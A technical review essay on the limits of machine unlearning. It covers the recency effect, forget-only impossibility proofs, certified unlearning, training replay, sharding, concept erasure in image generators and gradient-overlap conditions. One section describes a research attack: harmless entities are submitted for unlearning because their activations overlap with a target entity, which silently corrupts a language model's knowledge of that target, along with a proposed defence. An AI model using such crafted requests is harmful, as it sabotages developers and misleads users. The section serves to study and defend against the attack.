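Unlearning was slowest when the model had just learned the refusals. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect. They mention one exception among the 15 combinations of model and method, but their table contains two, both with SimNPO. When the largest Qwen model had learned the refusals last, gradient ascent and NPO made refusals slightly more likely, averaged over the different wordings.

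Part of the effect may arise because gradient ascent pushes only weakly on answers the model is nearly certain of, such as refusals it has just learned. This can't explain all of it, because in two of the Llama models, versions that began with nearly identical predictions still diverged during unlearning.

The recency effect may be compatible with Deeb and Roger's result that gradient difference removed recently taught birthdays but not facts from the original training. Yu and colleagues measured how fast an answer became improbable, while Deeb and Roger measured whether retraining could bring it back. A method might take longer to suppress recent knowledge and still remove more of it.

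The order also changed the side effects. After gradient ascent, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's mathematics accuracy rose by 6 points when the refusals had come first and fell by 23 points when they had come third. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy losses that varied by over 20 per cent, but the 13-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy rose by 12 to 36 points, and it rose most when the refusals had come last. Perhaps training on refusals had interfered with its mathematics and unlearning undid the interference.

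In a smaller experiment, they taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model three responses to each of 40 unsafe prompts: a refusal and two differently worded openings to a harmful answer. They then used gradient ascent on one of the harmful wordings. Under four of the six possible training orders, only that wording became less likely. Under the other two, in which the model had learned the targeted wording first, both harmful wordings became less likely than the refusal. With six runs this could be a coincidence, but it fits the recency effect, since the oldest material was again the easiest to unlearn.

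These results are good evidence that outcomes depend on training history, but weaker evidence about retrain equivalence, because Yu and colleagues didn't measure how far any of the models was from a retrained one. They also repeated few of the runs, because training 20 models and unlearning 60 took so much compute. For the small Qwen model, results from four random seeds were similar for the first few steps and then diverged.

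### Different data, same model

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* covers every algorithm that receives only the trained model and the forget set, so its result also applies to more sophisticated local rules.

A "shared-deletion example" uses datasets that produce the same model before a deletion but need different models after it. Suppose a learner has to find the point on a line where the positive examples begin, and it stores only the position of the leftmost one. One dataset has positive examples at 3, 5 and 9, and another has them at 3, 8 and 9. The learner stores 3 in both cases. Someone then asks it to forget the example at 3. Retraining would give 5 for the first dataset and 8 for the second, but the unlearning algorithm receives the same model and the same request each time, so it can't give the right answer for both.

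Allowing approximate answers doesn't remove the problem. Researchers often measure how close unlearning is to retraining with a number $\varepsilon$, where no outcome may be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely under one as under the other. The paper uses a related measure called Rényi divergence, but $\varepsilon$ is easier to follow. Suppose 100 datasets all produce the same model, but each requires a different model after the deletion. The unlearning algorithm must use the same probabilities for all 100 datasets, so it produces at least one of the required models with a probability of 1 per cent or less. If retraining would produce that model 99 per cent of the time, the two probabilities differ by a factor of at least 99, and $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln 99\approx4.6$.

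The proof gives such datasets for the median and for a standard classifier called the hard-margin support vector machine, where the retrained models can be arbitrarily far apart even when the request removes only one example. It also gives a general recipe for building them for any learner that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes, provided a limited number of examples is enough to single out any rule. In this recipe, the forget set contains enough copies of examples supporting one rule to outweigh the rest of the data. Every dataset therefore produces that rule, and the differences between the datasets affect the result only after those copies are removed.

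### How much a model would have to remember

Forget-only unlearning can still succeed if the model has kept enough information about its training data. In the extreme case, if the model stored all of its data, an unlearning algorithm could recover the retained part and retrain the model on it. The second half of the paper calculates how much a model needs to store.

Consider the learner that finds the leftmost positive example, with $n$ training examples and $N$ possible positions. On the datasets used in the proof, its output carries $\log_2(N/n)$ bits of information about the data. To match retraining exactly after requests to delete up to $m$ examples, it would need at least

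$$m\,\log_2\frac{N}{n}$$

bits, as long as $m$ is no more than half of $n$. With a million positions, 1,000 examples and deletions of up to 100, ordinary training keeps about 10 bits and unlearning needs about 1,000. The requirement falls somewhat if the match only has to be approximate.

In another case, a form of regression is fitted to data in which opposing examples balance. Every weight is therefore zero, and the model contains no information about which dataset produced it. To support exact deletion of single examples, a system would have to store about 0.2 bits per training example.

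Nobody has calculated these amounts for a language model. Large networks memorise a good deal of their training text, so they may hold more of the information needed for unlearning than these simple learners do. The paper leaves open whether an algorithm could recover and use that information, and which observed failures of unlearning come from missing information and which from poor algorithms. However, a model that memorises more of its data to support deletion also gives an attacker more to extract.

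### Guarantees for methods that have the data

Neither proof applies to an algorithm that can consult the retained data. Certified unlearning usually allows this. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, define it as a procedure that receives the trained model, the full dataset $D$ and the forget set $F$, and whose result is provably close to that of some training procedure run on the retained data alone. For every set $S$ of possible models,

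$$\Pr[\text{unlearned}\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\text{retrained}\in S]+\delta,$$

and the same inequality must hold with the two models exchanged. The extra term $\delta$ allows for a small probability that the guarantee fails.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested several methods with an audit. In each run, they chose half of a group of candidate batches, trained a model on those and the retained data, and then unlearned the chosen batches. An auditor who saw only the resulting model had to guess which batches it had been trained on. Guessing consistently better than chance proves that $\varepsilon$ is above a certain value.

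On a set of small images and on Shakespeare's text, the auditor produced only very small lower bounds on $\varepsilon$ for two certified methods. One adds noise during fine-tuning, and the other rewinds training to an earlier point and continues without the forgotten data. For methods without a guarantee, the bounds often exceeded 50 or 60. An $\varepsilon$ of 50 would allow some outcomes to be $5\times10^{21}$ times as likely under one procedure as under the other. The methods that failed included gradient ascent and plain fine-tuning on the retain set, so an algorithm can fail even with access to the retained data.

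Most guarantees for certified unlearning hold only for convex losses, where training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. Neural networks don't have such losses. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026), which adjusts the added noise to the example being removed, identifies non-linear training as the main obstacle to extending its guarantee to deep networks. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) proves that, for the losses in its title, certified unlearning must lose at least a certain amount of accuracy, and it describes a method that loses little more than this minimum.

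*The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* shows that some standard certified unlearning techniques can take longer than retraining, even to remove one example, when the forgotten data differ greatly from the retained data.

A partial sample of the retained data helps in proportion to its size. In *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026), the algorithm has the trained model, the forget set and a sample of $n$ retained examples. For a model with $p$ parameters, the proof shows that any such algorithm must make an additional error proportional to

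$$\sqrt{p/n}.$$

Quadrupling the number of retained examples halves this error. The result comes from a simple statistical model, but it suggests why a retain set of general Wikipedia text may be a poor substitute for the network's training data.

*The Fundamental Limits of LLM Unlearning*, a 2025 workshop paper by Srivastava, makes the much broader claim that exact unlearning for language models is coNP-hard, which would put it among the problems that computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can solve in general. Assuming a standard conjecture about hard problems, it also claims that the minimum running time for approximate unlearning grows almost in proportion to a quantity $T$. But retraining already achieves exact unlearning in about the time of one training run, so the hardness claim can apply only to a version of the problem that excludes retraining. It is therefore poor evidence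 that unlearning is infeasible for a developer who has the data.

### Replaying a logged training run

A developer who keeps detailed records can delete examples exactly. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) logged the order of the examples, the random seed and the learning rate for every small batch during fine-tuning, and saved copies of the model along the way. To delete some examples, the program loads the last copy saved before any of them appeared, then repeats the rest of the run, replacing each deleted example with a dummy that has zero weight.

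For a model with 2.8 billion parameters and a random 5 per cent of the examples deleted, the result was bit-for-bit identical to that of a separate run from the same starting point without those examples. The two runs shared much of their code, so the comparison wouldn't reveal a mistake in the shared code.

The saving in computation was almost nothing. The replay took 3,136 seconds and the original run 3,183, because one of the deleted examples had appeared near the very beginning. If $m$ deleted examples are scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the expected share of the run to repeat is about

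$$\frac{m}{m+1}.$$

On average, replay repeats half the run to delete one example and 95 per cent to delete 20. It takes little compute only when all the deleted examples came late. In a smaller model, deleting 1 per cent of the examples from the late part of the run meant repeating 41 per cent of the run.

Replay also shows that the retrained model depends on how retraining is defined. When Abdullah X removed the same examples but closed up the gaps, the remaining examples moved into different batches and the weights came out different. Both runs trained on exactly the retained data, so either could serve as the retrained model. On the TOFU benchmark, a model after exact deletion had a forget quality of about 0.00000004, far below the usual threshold of 0.05. The reference model for that score came from someone else's training run, so the failure doesn't count against the deletion, but it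 is a reason to doubt a score that compares models with different training histories.

The method works only for training that the developer logged. These experiments logged a period of fine-tuning on one graphics processor, so the method can't remove anything the models had learned earlier. *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (2021) describes an earlier scheme that stores which examples each step used and, in one version, every intermediate model. For a network with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, saving the model at each of 100,000 steps would take 1.4 million gigabytes.

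### Training on separate shards

SISA splits the training data into parts, called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. Each example influences only one model, so the developer retrains only that model when the example is deleted. Shankar and colleagues judged that SISA requires too much computation for current language models.

With 20 shards of equal size, a single request takes a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining. Twenty random requests would affect about 13 shards on average, so much of the saving disappears if the developer handles them together. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which generally makes it worse. A later system called S3T reduces this problem by adding small trainable components to a shared model and training different components on different data. Retraining a component doesn't remove anything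 the shared model learned beforehand.

Sharding works partly because it prevents one set of weights from mixing information from all the training data, so its success isn't evidence about whether mixed storage can be undone. Replay is better evidence because it uses an ordinary network trained in nearly the ordinary way.

### Missing information and mixed storage

The learner that stores the leftmost positive example keeps a single number, so it has no overlapping features or weights shared between facts. Forget-only unlearning still can't match retraining. Overwriting the 3 with a fixed number such as 50 easily removes all trace of the forgotten example, but the algorithm can't work out whether the new number should be 5 or 8 because the model kept too little about the other examples. Under the limit explanation, by contrast, unlearning fails because networks keep the unwanted material too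 thoroughly mixed with the rest.

In both proofs, the limit comes from withholding the retained data from the algorithm. With that data, the algorithm could look up the next example on the line in one proof, or train again on stage B in the other, without any change to how the model stores information. Yu and colleagues describe the limit as a choice of two out of three properties: using only the forget set, working without the training history, and guaranteeing retrain equivalence.

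This limit doesn't apply to most of the methods that failed the held-out fact test. Gradient difference and RMU both use a retain set, and neither had to reproduce a retrained model to pass. The proofs therefore can't explain why the facts came back. They also don't settle the middle claim, that no edit using a practical amount of compute can remove the information from a trained network. Replay deletes examples exactly, even from a network that mixes them with everything else, but when the examples are scattered through training it takes nearly as much compute as the original run.

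## How overlap between concepts limits erasure

The theorem in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* implies that nobody can thoroughly erase one concept, such as horses, from an image generator without disturbing others whose representations overlap with it. Unlike the proofs about forget-only unlearning, this theorem depends on overlap, so it is the most direct statement of the view that unlearning fails because of how neural networks store information.

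### Measuring overlap

The main experiments use Stable Diffusion v1.4, which turns a text prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it over 50 steps. At step 25, the researchers record the activations at one middle layer where the prompt influences the picture. They average these into a single list of numbers, which represents the prompt as a point in space. The horse region includes everything within a small radius of the points for prompts that produce horses, so it has a volume.

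The overlap coefficient $\kappa$ is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy. If $R_u$ is the target's region and $R_c$ the region of another concept $c$, then

$$\kappa=\frac{\operatorname{vol}\big(R_u\cap\bigcup_{c\neq u}R_c\big)}{\operatorname{vol}(R_u)}.$$

These volumes are impractical to compute, so the researchers estimate $\kappa$ from 50 prompts per concept. They count the horse points that are at least as close to a point from a related concept as two typical horse points are to each other. The estimates are 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle.

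Two further numbers describe the edited model. Robust erasure at level $\varepsilon$ means that no prompt produces the target with a probability above $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, even the most suggestive prompt draws a horse at most one time in 20. Preservation at level $\gamma$ means that the edit moves the activations for other concepts by less than $\gamma$ on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\,\lVert\Phi_{\mathrm{after}}(p)-\Phi_{\mathrm{before}}(p)\rVert<\gamma,$$

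where $\Phi(p)$ is the point for prompt $p$, and the average gives every concept except the target equal weight.

### The bound and its proof

The theorem relates the three numbers:

$$\gamma\ge\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}.$$

The constant $L$ comes from a smoothness assumption. If two activations are a distance $d$ apart, the probabilities of drawing the concept from them can differ by at most $Ld$.

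The proof starts with a prompt that always produced a horse. After robust erasure, the probability of a horse is at most $\varepsilon$, so it has fallen by at least $1-\varepsilon$. By smoothness, the activation must have moved at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Some prompts for other concepts, such as donkeys, also have activations inside the horse region, and the proof assumes that the edit moves these just as far. If they make up at least a share $\kappa$ of all prompts for other concepts, the average movement across all those prompts is at least $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)/L$, which is the bound.

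For horse, $\kappa$ is 0.81. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and, for illustration, $L$ is 2. Each horse prompt must then move at least 0.95 / 2 = 0.475, and prompts for other concepts must move at least 0.81 × 0.475, or about 0.38, on average. The researchers also estimated $L$ by rewording prompts and comparing the changes in activations and pictures. Their estimate of 0.174 raises the minimum for other concepts to about 4.4. The six methods they checked moved horse prompts by about 6 to 16.

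If $\varepsilon$ is zero and $\kappa$ is not, then $\gamma$ can't be zero. Perfect erasure would therefore always disturb something else.

### Where the proof assumes too much

The researchers assume a minimum displacement separately, but smoothness already implies one for prompts that reliably produced the target. Extending the argument from the target's region to prompts for other concepts is harder to justify.

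That step needs at least a share $\kappa$ of the other concepts' prompts to fall in the overlap. The researchers say this holds when prompts are spread roughly evenly through each region. But $\kappa$ measures the overlap as a share of the target's region, while the proof needs it as a share of the region the other concepts fill. Suppose the horse region has a volume of 10, and other concepts fill a volume of 100, including 8 of the horse region. Then $\kappa$ is 0.8, but only 8 per cent of the other concepts' prompts would fall in the overlap if they were spread evenly.

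The difference is large in the experiments, whose main list has 65 concepts. Horse overlaps with seven of the other 64, and its reported overlap with the rest is negligible. Even if every prompt for those seven fell in the horse region, they would make up only 11 per cent of the average, and the minimum of 4.4 would drop to about 0.6. Averaging over the seven neighbours alone would give a stronger result, but it would depend on how many of their prompts fall in the horse region, which is a different number from $\kappa$.

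It is also unclear why erasing horses would require moving a donkey prompt in the overlap, since that prompt already produced a donkey before the edit. The proof relies on continuity, which amounts to assuming that an edit can't affect nearby activations differently. But under the smoothness assumption, a prompt that always draws a horse and one that never does must be at least $1/L$ apart, or 5.7 with the measured $L$. Moving a horse prompt by 5.7 could therefore be enough to turn it into a donkey prompt without moving the existing donkey prompts.

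The estimate of $\kappa$ can't rule out such an edit, because it measures how close the concepts' activations are, which is a poor guide to whether anything separates them. For example, suppose each activation has two numbers. The first depends on the scene and varies evenly from 0 to 10, and the second is +1 for a horse and −1 for a donkey. Two horse points are typically 2.9 apart, but "a horse in a field" and "a donkey in a field" are only 2 apart. Every horse point then counts as overlapping, so the estimate is 1, although the second number separates the animals perfectly. The researchers used the same prompt templates for every concept, so shared scenery could inflate their estimates in this way.

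### Thirteen methods

The experiments don't depend on the proof. The researchers erased each of the five concepts with thirteen methods, then generated pictures from prompts that named the concept, from indirect prompts such as "a jockey at the racetrack", and from prompts for neighbouring and unrelated concepts. An automatic classifier gave each picture one of the 65 labels. The table shows averages for six of the methods, and its last two columns give accuracy relative to the original model.

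| Method | Target gone when named (%) | Target returns on indirect prompts (%) | Neighbours kept (%) | Unrelated concepts kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 58.7 | 100 | 100 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 | 70.8 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 | 89.2 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 | 99.3 |

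STEREO, which fine-tunes the model against prompts that bring the erased concept back, erased concepts almost completely but kept only 18.0 per cent of the model's accuracy on neighbouring concepts. SEOT, which adjusts the prompt's representation while the model runs, kept 85.1 per cent, but the erased concept still appeared in 24.5 per cent of the pictures generated from indirect prompts. No method averaged both above 90 per cent on erasure and above 80 per cent on neighbouring concepts.

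This is good evidence that current methods face a trade-off, but STEREO lost far more than that trade-off requires. SLD, which steers the picture away from the concept at each step, matched STEREO's erasure of named concepts to within 0.2 points, let fewer concepts return, and preserved more than three times as much of the neighbouring concepts. Overlap therefore can't have forced STEREO's drop from 58.8 to 18.0. However, SLD and SEOT leave the weights unchanged, so they suppress a concept without removing it. None of the tests involved fine-tuning an erased model to see whether the concept came back, so "robust" here means robust to prompts.

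The results for STEREO follow the overlap estimates. It kept 32.0 per cent of the neighbouring ability for castle, 27.6 for cat, 14.7 for horse, 13.8 for bear and 1.8 for dog, so retention fell as $\kappa$ rose. But for castle it destroyed two thirds of that ability, although only about a quarter of the region overlaps. The researchers point out that the bound gives the minimum loss, which a crude method can exceed. In their account, STEREO suppresses every direction spanned by the prompts it trains against, whether or not neighbours use those directions. The castle results for other methods support this account. AdvUnlearn removed castles from every picture when the prompt named them, and from all but 1 per cent when the prompt was indirect, yet it kept 83.1 per cent of the neighbouring ability. SEOT kept 98.2 per cent.

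To see whether the pattern depended on castle, the researchers tested four methods on five more concepts. As the overlap $\kappa$ more than doubled, from 0.37 for snake to 0.83 for car, the average share of neighbours kept fell steadily, but only from 65.0 to 58.8 per cent, so the share lost grew by less than a fifth.

A better argument for the limit is that the successes involved the two concepts with the least overlap, castle and snake. The researchers found three cases with over 90 per cent erasure and over 80 per cent of the neighbours kept, two for castle and one for snake. No method achieved this in the detailed results for the other eight concepts.

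### Forgetting dogs and keeping labradors

The choice of neighbours complicates all of these results. The neighbours for dog are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, so a successful method would have to stop the model from drawing dogs while still letting it draw labradors. Horse has the same problem, because four of its seven neighbours are pony, mare, stallion and foal.

Under the formal definition, a concept is robustly erased only if no prompt can produce it. If a labrador counts as a dog, robustly erasing dogs means erasing labradors, even if the network stores every breed separately. A model trained on data with all pictures of dogs filtered out couldn't draw labradors either. The conflict between erasing dogs and keeping labradors doesn't show up in the classifier's results because the classifier gives each picture only one label, so a picture labelled "labrador" doesn't count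 as a dog.

The erasure of snake was incomplete even though it scored well. The method ESD removed snakes from 97.9 per cent of the pictures whose prompts named them, and it kept 81.3 per cent of the neighbours. But the neighbours are anaconda, boa, cobra, garter snake, king snake, python and rattlesnake, so the model could still draw snakes when the user asked for a particular kind.

Some of the measured damage therefore comes from incompatible requirements. Donkeys and zebras are a fairer test for horse, and STEREO damaged both of those too. A cleaner experiment would fix in advance which pictures count as the target, exclude those from the neighbours, and compare the edited models with one trained without the target.

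### Moving an activation is not losing an ability

The bound concerns how far an activation moves, but people who use image generators care about how much the picture changes. Smoothness ensures that a small movement changes the picture only slightly. A large movement needn't change it at all, however, because later layers may respond to the new activation as they did to the old one.

Two erasure methods can move the activations for neighbouring prompts by similar distances but keep very different shares of the neighbours. When erasing dogs, ESD moved these activations by 235.4 on average and STEREO moved them by 257.0, which is 9 per cent further, but ESD kept 93.5 per cent of the neighbours and STEREO kept 1.8 per cent. (These distances are larger than the earlier ones because the activations come from a different layer and were not averaged.) STEREO also moved castle's neighbours only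 a third as far as cat's, yet it kept nearly the same share of both.

The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the outcome a developer wants. A model retrained from fresh weights without horse pictures could still draw donkeys very well. Its activations would differ greatly from the original's, so its $\gamma$ would be huge and it would easily satisfy the bound.

The researchers also tested the bound by calculating, for STEREO, the $L$ that would make it exact for each concept. The five values agreed to within 8 per cent, which they take as a sign that STEREO operates close to the bound. But they measured the movement at one layer and $\kappa$ at another. At the layer where they measured movement, their own estimates of $\kappa$ are 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat. Using those estimates gives an $L$ of about 0.0050 for castle and 0.0015 for cat, so the values no longer agree.

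### One layer and the whole network

The estimates of $\kappa$ vary greatly with the layer and step the researchers measure. Castle's ranges from 0.00 to 0.39 across six layers at step 25. At the middle layer, it is 0.77 at step 10 and 0.20 at step 40. The ranking of the concepts is more stable, and the researchers base their claims on it. But the absolute values matter for deletion, because if castles and palaces overlap at one layer but not at another, an edit could target the layer where they don't overlap.

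The smoothness assumption would have to exclude edits that change only the layers and steps after the point of measurement. Such an edit could stop the model from drawing castles without changing any activation at that point, and then no finite $L$ would satisfy the assumption. In an extreme case, a program that inspects each finished picture and blanks out any horse would meet the definition of robust erasure without changing any activation. The researchers checked smoothness by comparing different prompts in the original model, but the proof compares the original model with the edited one on the same prompt.

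The bound also treats the original model's representations as fixed, although they vary between models. Castle's $\kappa$ is 0.27 in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 0.72 in the later SDXL. Wybitul and colleagues found that training can also change these representations. For a finished model, the question is whether anyone can separate concepts that already overlap.

### Separating overlapping entities in a language model

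*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* describes an attempt to do this. It starts from an attack in which the attacker asks a company to make its model forget a set of harmless entities. The attacker chooses them because their activations overlap with those of a different entity that the attacker wants to damage.

The researchers find such entities by rescaling the activations to remove patterns common to all of them, then looking for pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in any layer. They then unlearn the harmless entities with gradient ascent or NPO in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Another language model grades answers about each entity from 0 to 1.

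Across twelve combinations of model, subject and method, the attack lowered the grade for its target entities by an average of 0.331, although the unlearning request didn't include them. The grade for unrelated entities fell by 0.082. Unlearning the same number of randomly chosen entities lowered these grades by 0.052 and 0.027, respectively. One attacked model described Australia as a 2008 science fiction film. The overlapping pairs had moderately related meanings but almost no spelling in common, so someone reviewing the request would probably miss the danger.

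This shows that overlap in a language model can predict which knowledge will be damaged, as the limit explanation requires. The random requests are an imperfect control, because the researchers matched the number of entities but not how thoroughly the model forgot them. Gradient ascent and NPO are also not very selective, so the result doesn't show that a more selective method would do the same harm.

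The proposed defence, Superposition-Aware Unlearning Protection (SAUP), leaves the unlearning step alone. Before it, the company compares the requested entities with a list of entities it wants to protect and flags any that overlap. Afterwards, it trains the model to recover the flagged ones. The difficulty is that this training may also revive what the model was supposed to forget. SAUP therefore keeps raising the loss on the requested entities and adds a term that pushes their activations away from those of the protected ones. It also filters the recovery gradient. If $g_v$ is the gradient for the protected entities and $g_u$ the one for the requested entities, and the two point in similar directions, SAUP replaces $g_v$ with

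$$g_v-\frac{g_v\cdot g_u}{\lVert g_u\rVert^2}\,g_u.$$

For example, if $g_v=(3,4)$ and $g_u=(1,0)$, the recovery uses only $(0,4)$.

These are the average grades for the Llama model over six settings:

| | Original | After unlearning | After SAUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected entities | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Requested entities | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

SAUP restored about 85 per cent of what the protected entities had lost, but also about 40 per cent of what the entities requested for erasure had lost. In the Qwen model, it restored about two thirds of what the protected entities had lost and hardly any of what the requested ones had lost, but unlearning had not suppressed the requested entities much to begin with.

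The overlap largely disappeared. In the 30 pairs examined, the similarity between the model's activations when it read questions about the entities fell from 0.263 to 0.034, about the level of unrelated pairs. So further training can separate overlapping representations in a finished language model, and a bound calculated from the original overlap would no longer describe the model. But the separation mainly helped keep the requested entities suppressed, and didn't account for most of the recovery. In a test on one dataset, leaving out the term that separates the activations gave the protected entities a grade of 0.817 instead of 0.800, and the requested entities 0.450 instead of 0.367.

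The study included no relearning test. SAUP may have left the facts in the weights and moved the requested entities' activations to where the model no longer uses them.

### When a small update must do harm

Another way to express overlap is to compare the gradients on the forget set with those on the retained data. In *How Hard Can It Be?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) derive a condition under which no small update can improve forgetting without harming performance on the retained data.

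Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the average loss on the forget set and $g_r$ the gradient on the retained data. A small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights raises the first loss by about $g_f\cdot\Delta\theta$ and the second by about $g_r\cdot\Delta\theta$. The developer wants the first loss to rise by at least $Q$ and the second not to rise at all, with a step no longer than $r$. Chen and colleagues prove that, within this approximation, no such step exists exactly when

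$$g_r\cdot g_f>\sqrt{\lVert g_r\rVert^2\lVert g_f\rVert^2-\frac{Q^2\lVert g_r\rVert^2}{r^2}}.$$

(They call the product on the left $\kappa$, but it isn't the overlap coefficient of the image study.)

The condition is easier to read as an angle. Let $\phi$ be the angle between the two gradients, and let $q=Q/(r\lVert g_f\rVert)$, the demanded rise as a share of the largest rise that a step of this length could produce. When the gradients point in broadly similar directions, harm is unavoidable exactly when

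$$\sin\phi<q.$$

For example, if $g_r=(1,0)$ and $g_f=(0.8,\,0.6)$, a step along $(0,1)$ leaves the retained loss unchanged and raises the forget loss by 0.6 times the step's length. A developer who demands a rise of 0.7 times the step's length has to harm the retained data on average. If the developer demands half of the largest possible rise, harm is unavoidable only when the gradients are less than 30 degrees apart. If the developer demands a tenth, they must be less than 6 degrees apart.

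This limits only the speed of erasure, because some small enough step always raises one loss without raising the other, unless the gradients point in exactly the same direction. The condition also covers only one small step at a time, so it doesn't rule out methods such as UNDO, which damage a model and then repair it.

Chen and colleagues use the result in an unlearning method that takes the least harmful step that meets the demand and can stop when harm becomes unavoidable. In tests on small images, they made the forget set increasingly similar to the retained data. As the similarity increased, the product of the gradients rose almost linearly, and other unlearning methods also did worse. The product also rose as unlearning went on, which suggests that the harmless directions gradually run out.

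They then tested their method on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, using a version of TOFU in which the retained data included paraphrases of the forget set. The method still raised the loss on the forget set and lowered it on the retained data. Since the paraphrases state the same facts as the forget set, the loss on particular wordings can evidently rise while the model retains the information.

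The average loss can also hide harm to individual facts, since one retained fact may get worse as another improves. Protecting each fact would require a step that raises none of their losses. Every additional fact can rule out some directions, much as a harmless edit to the two-fact memory needed a direction at right angles to every other key. A language model has billions of weights and therefore many possible directions, but unlearning needs one that also raises the loss on the forget set. The experiments don't measure how many such directions remain for hazardous and ordinary virology.
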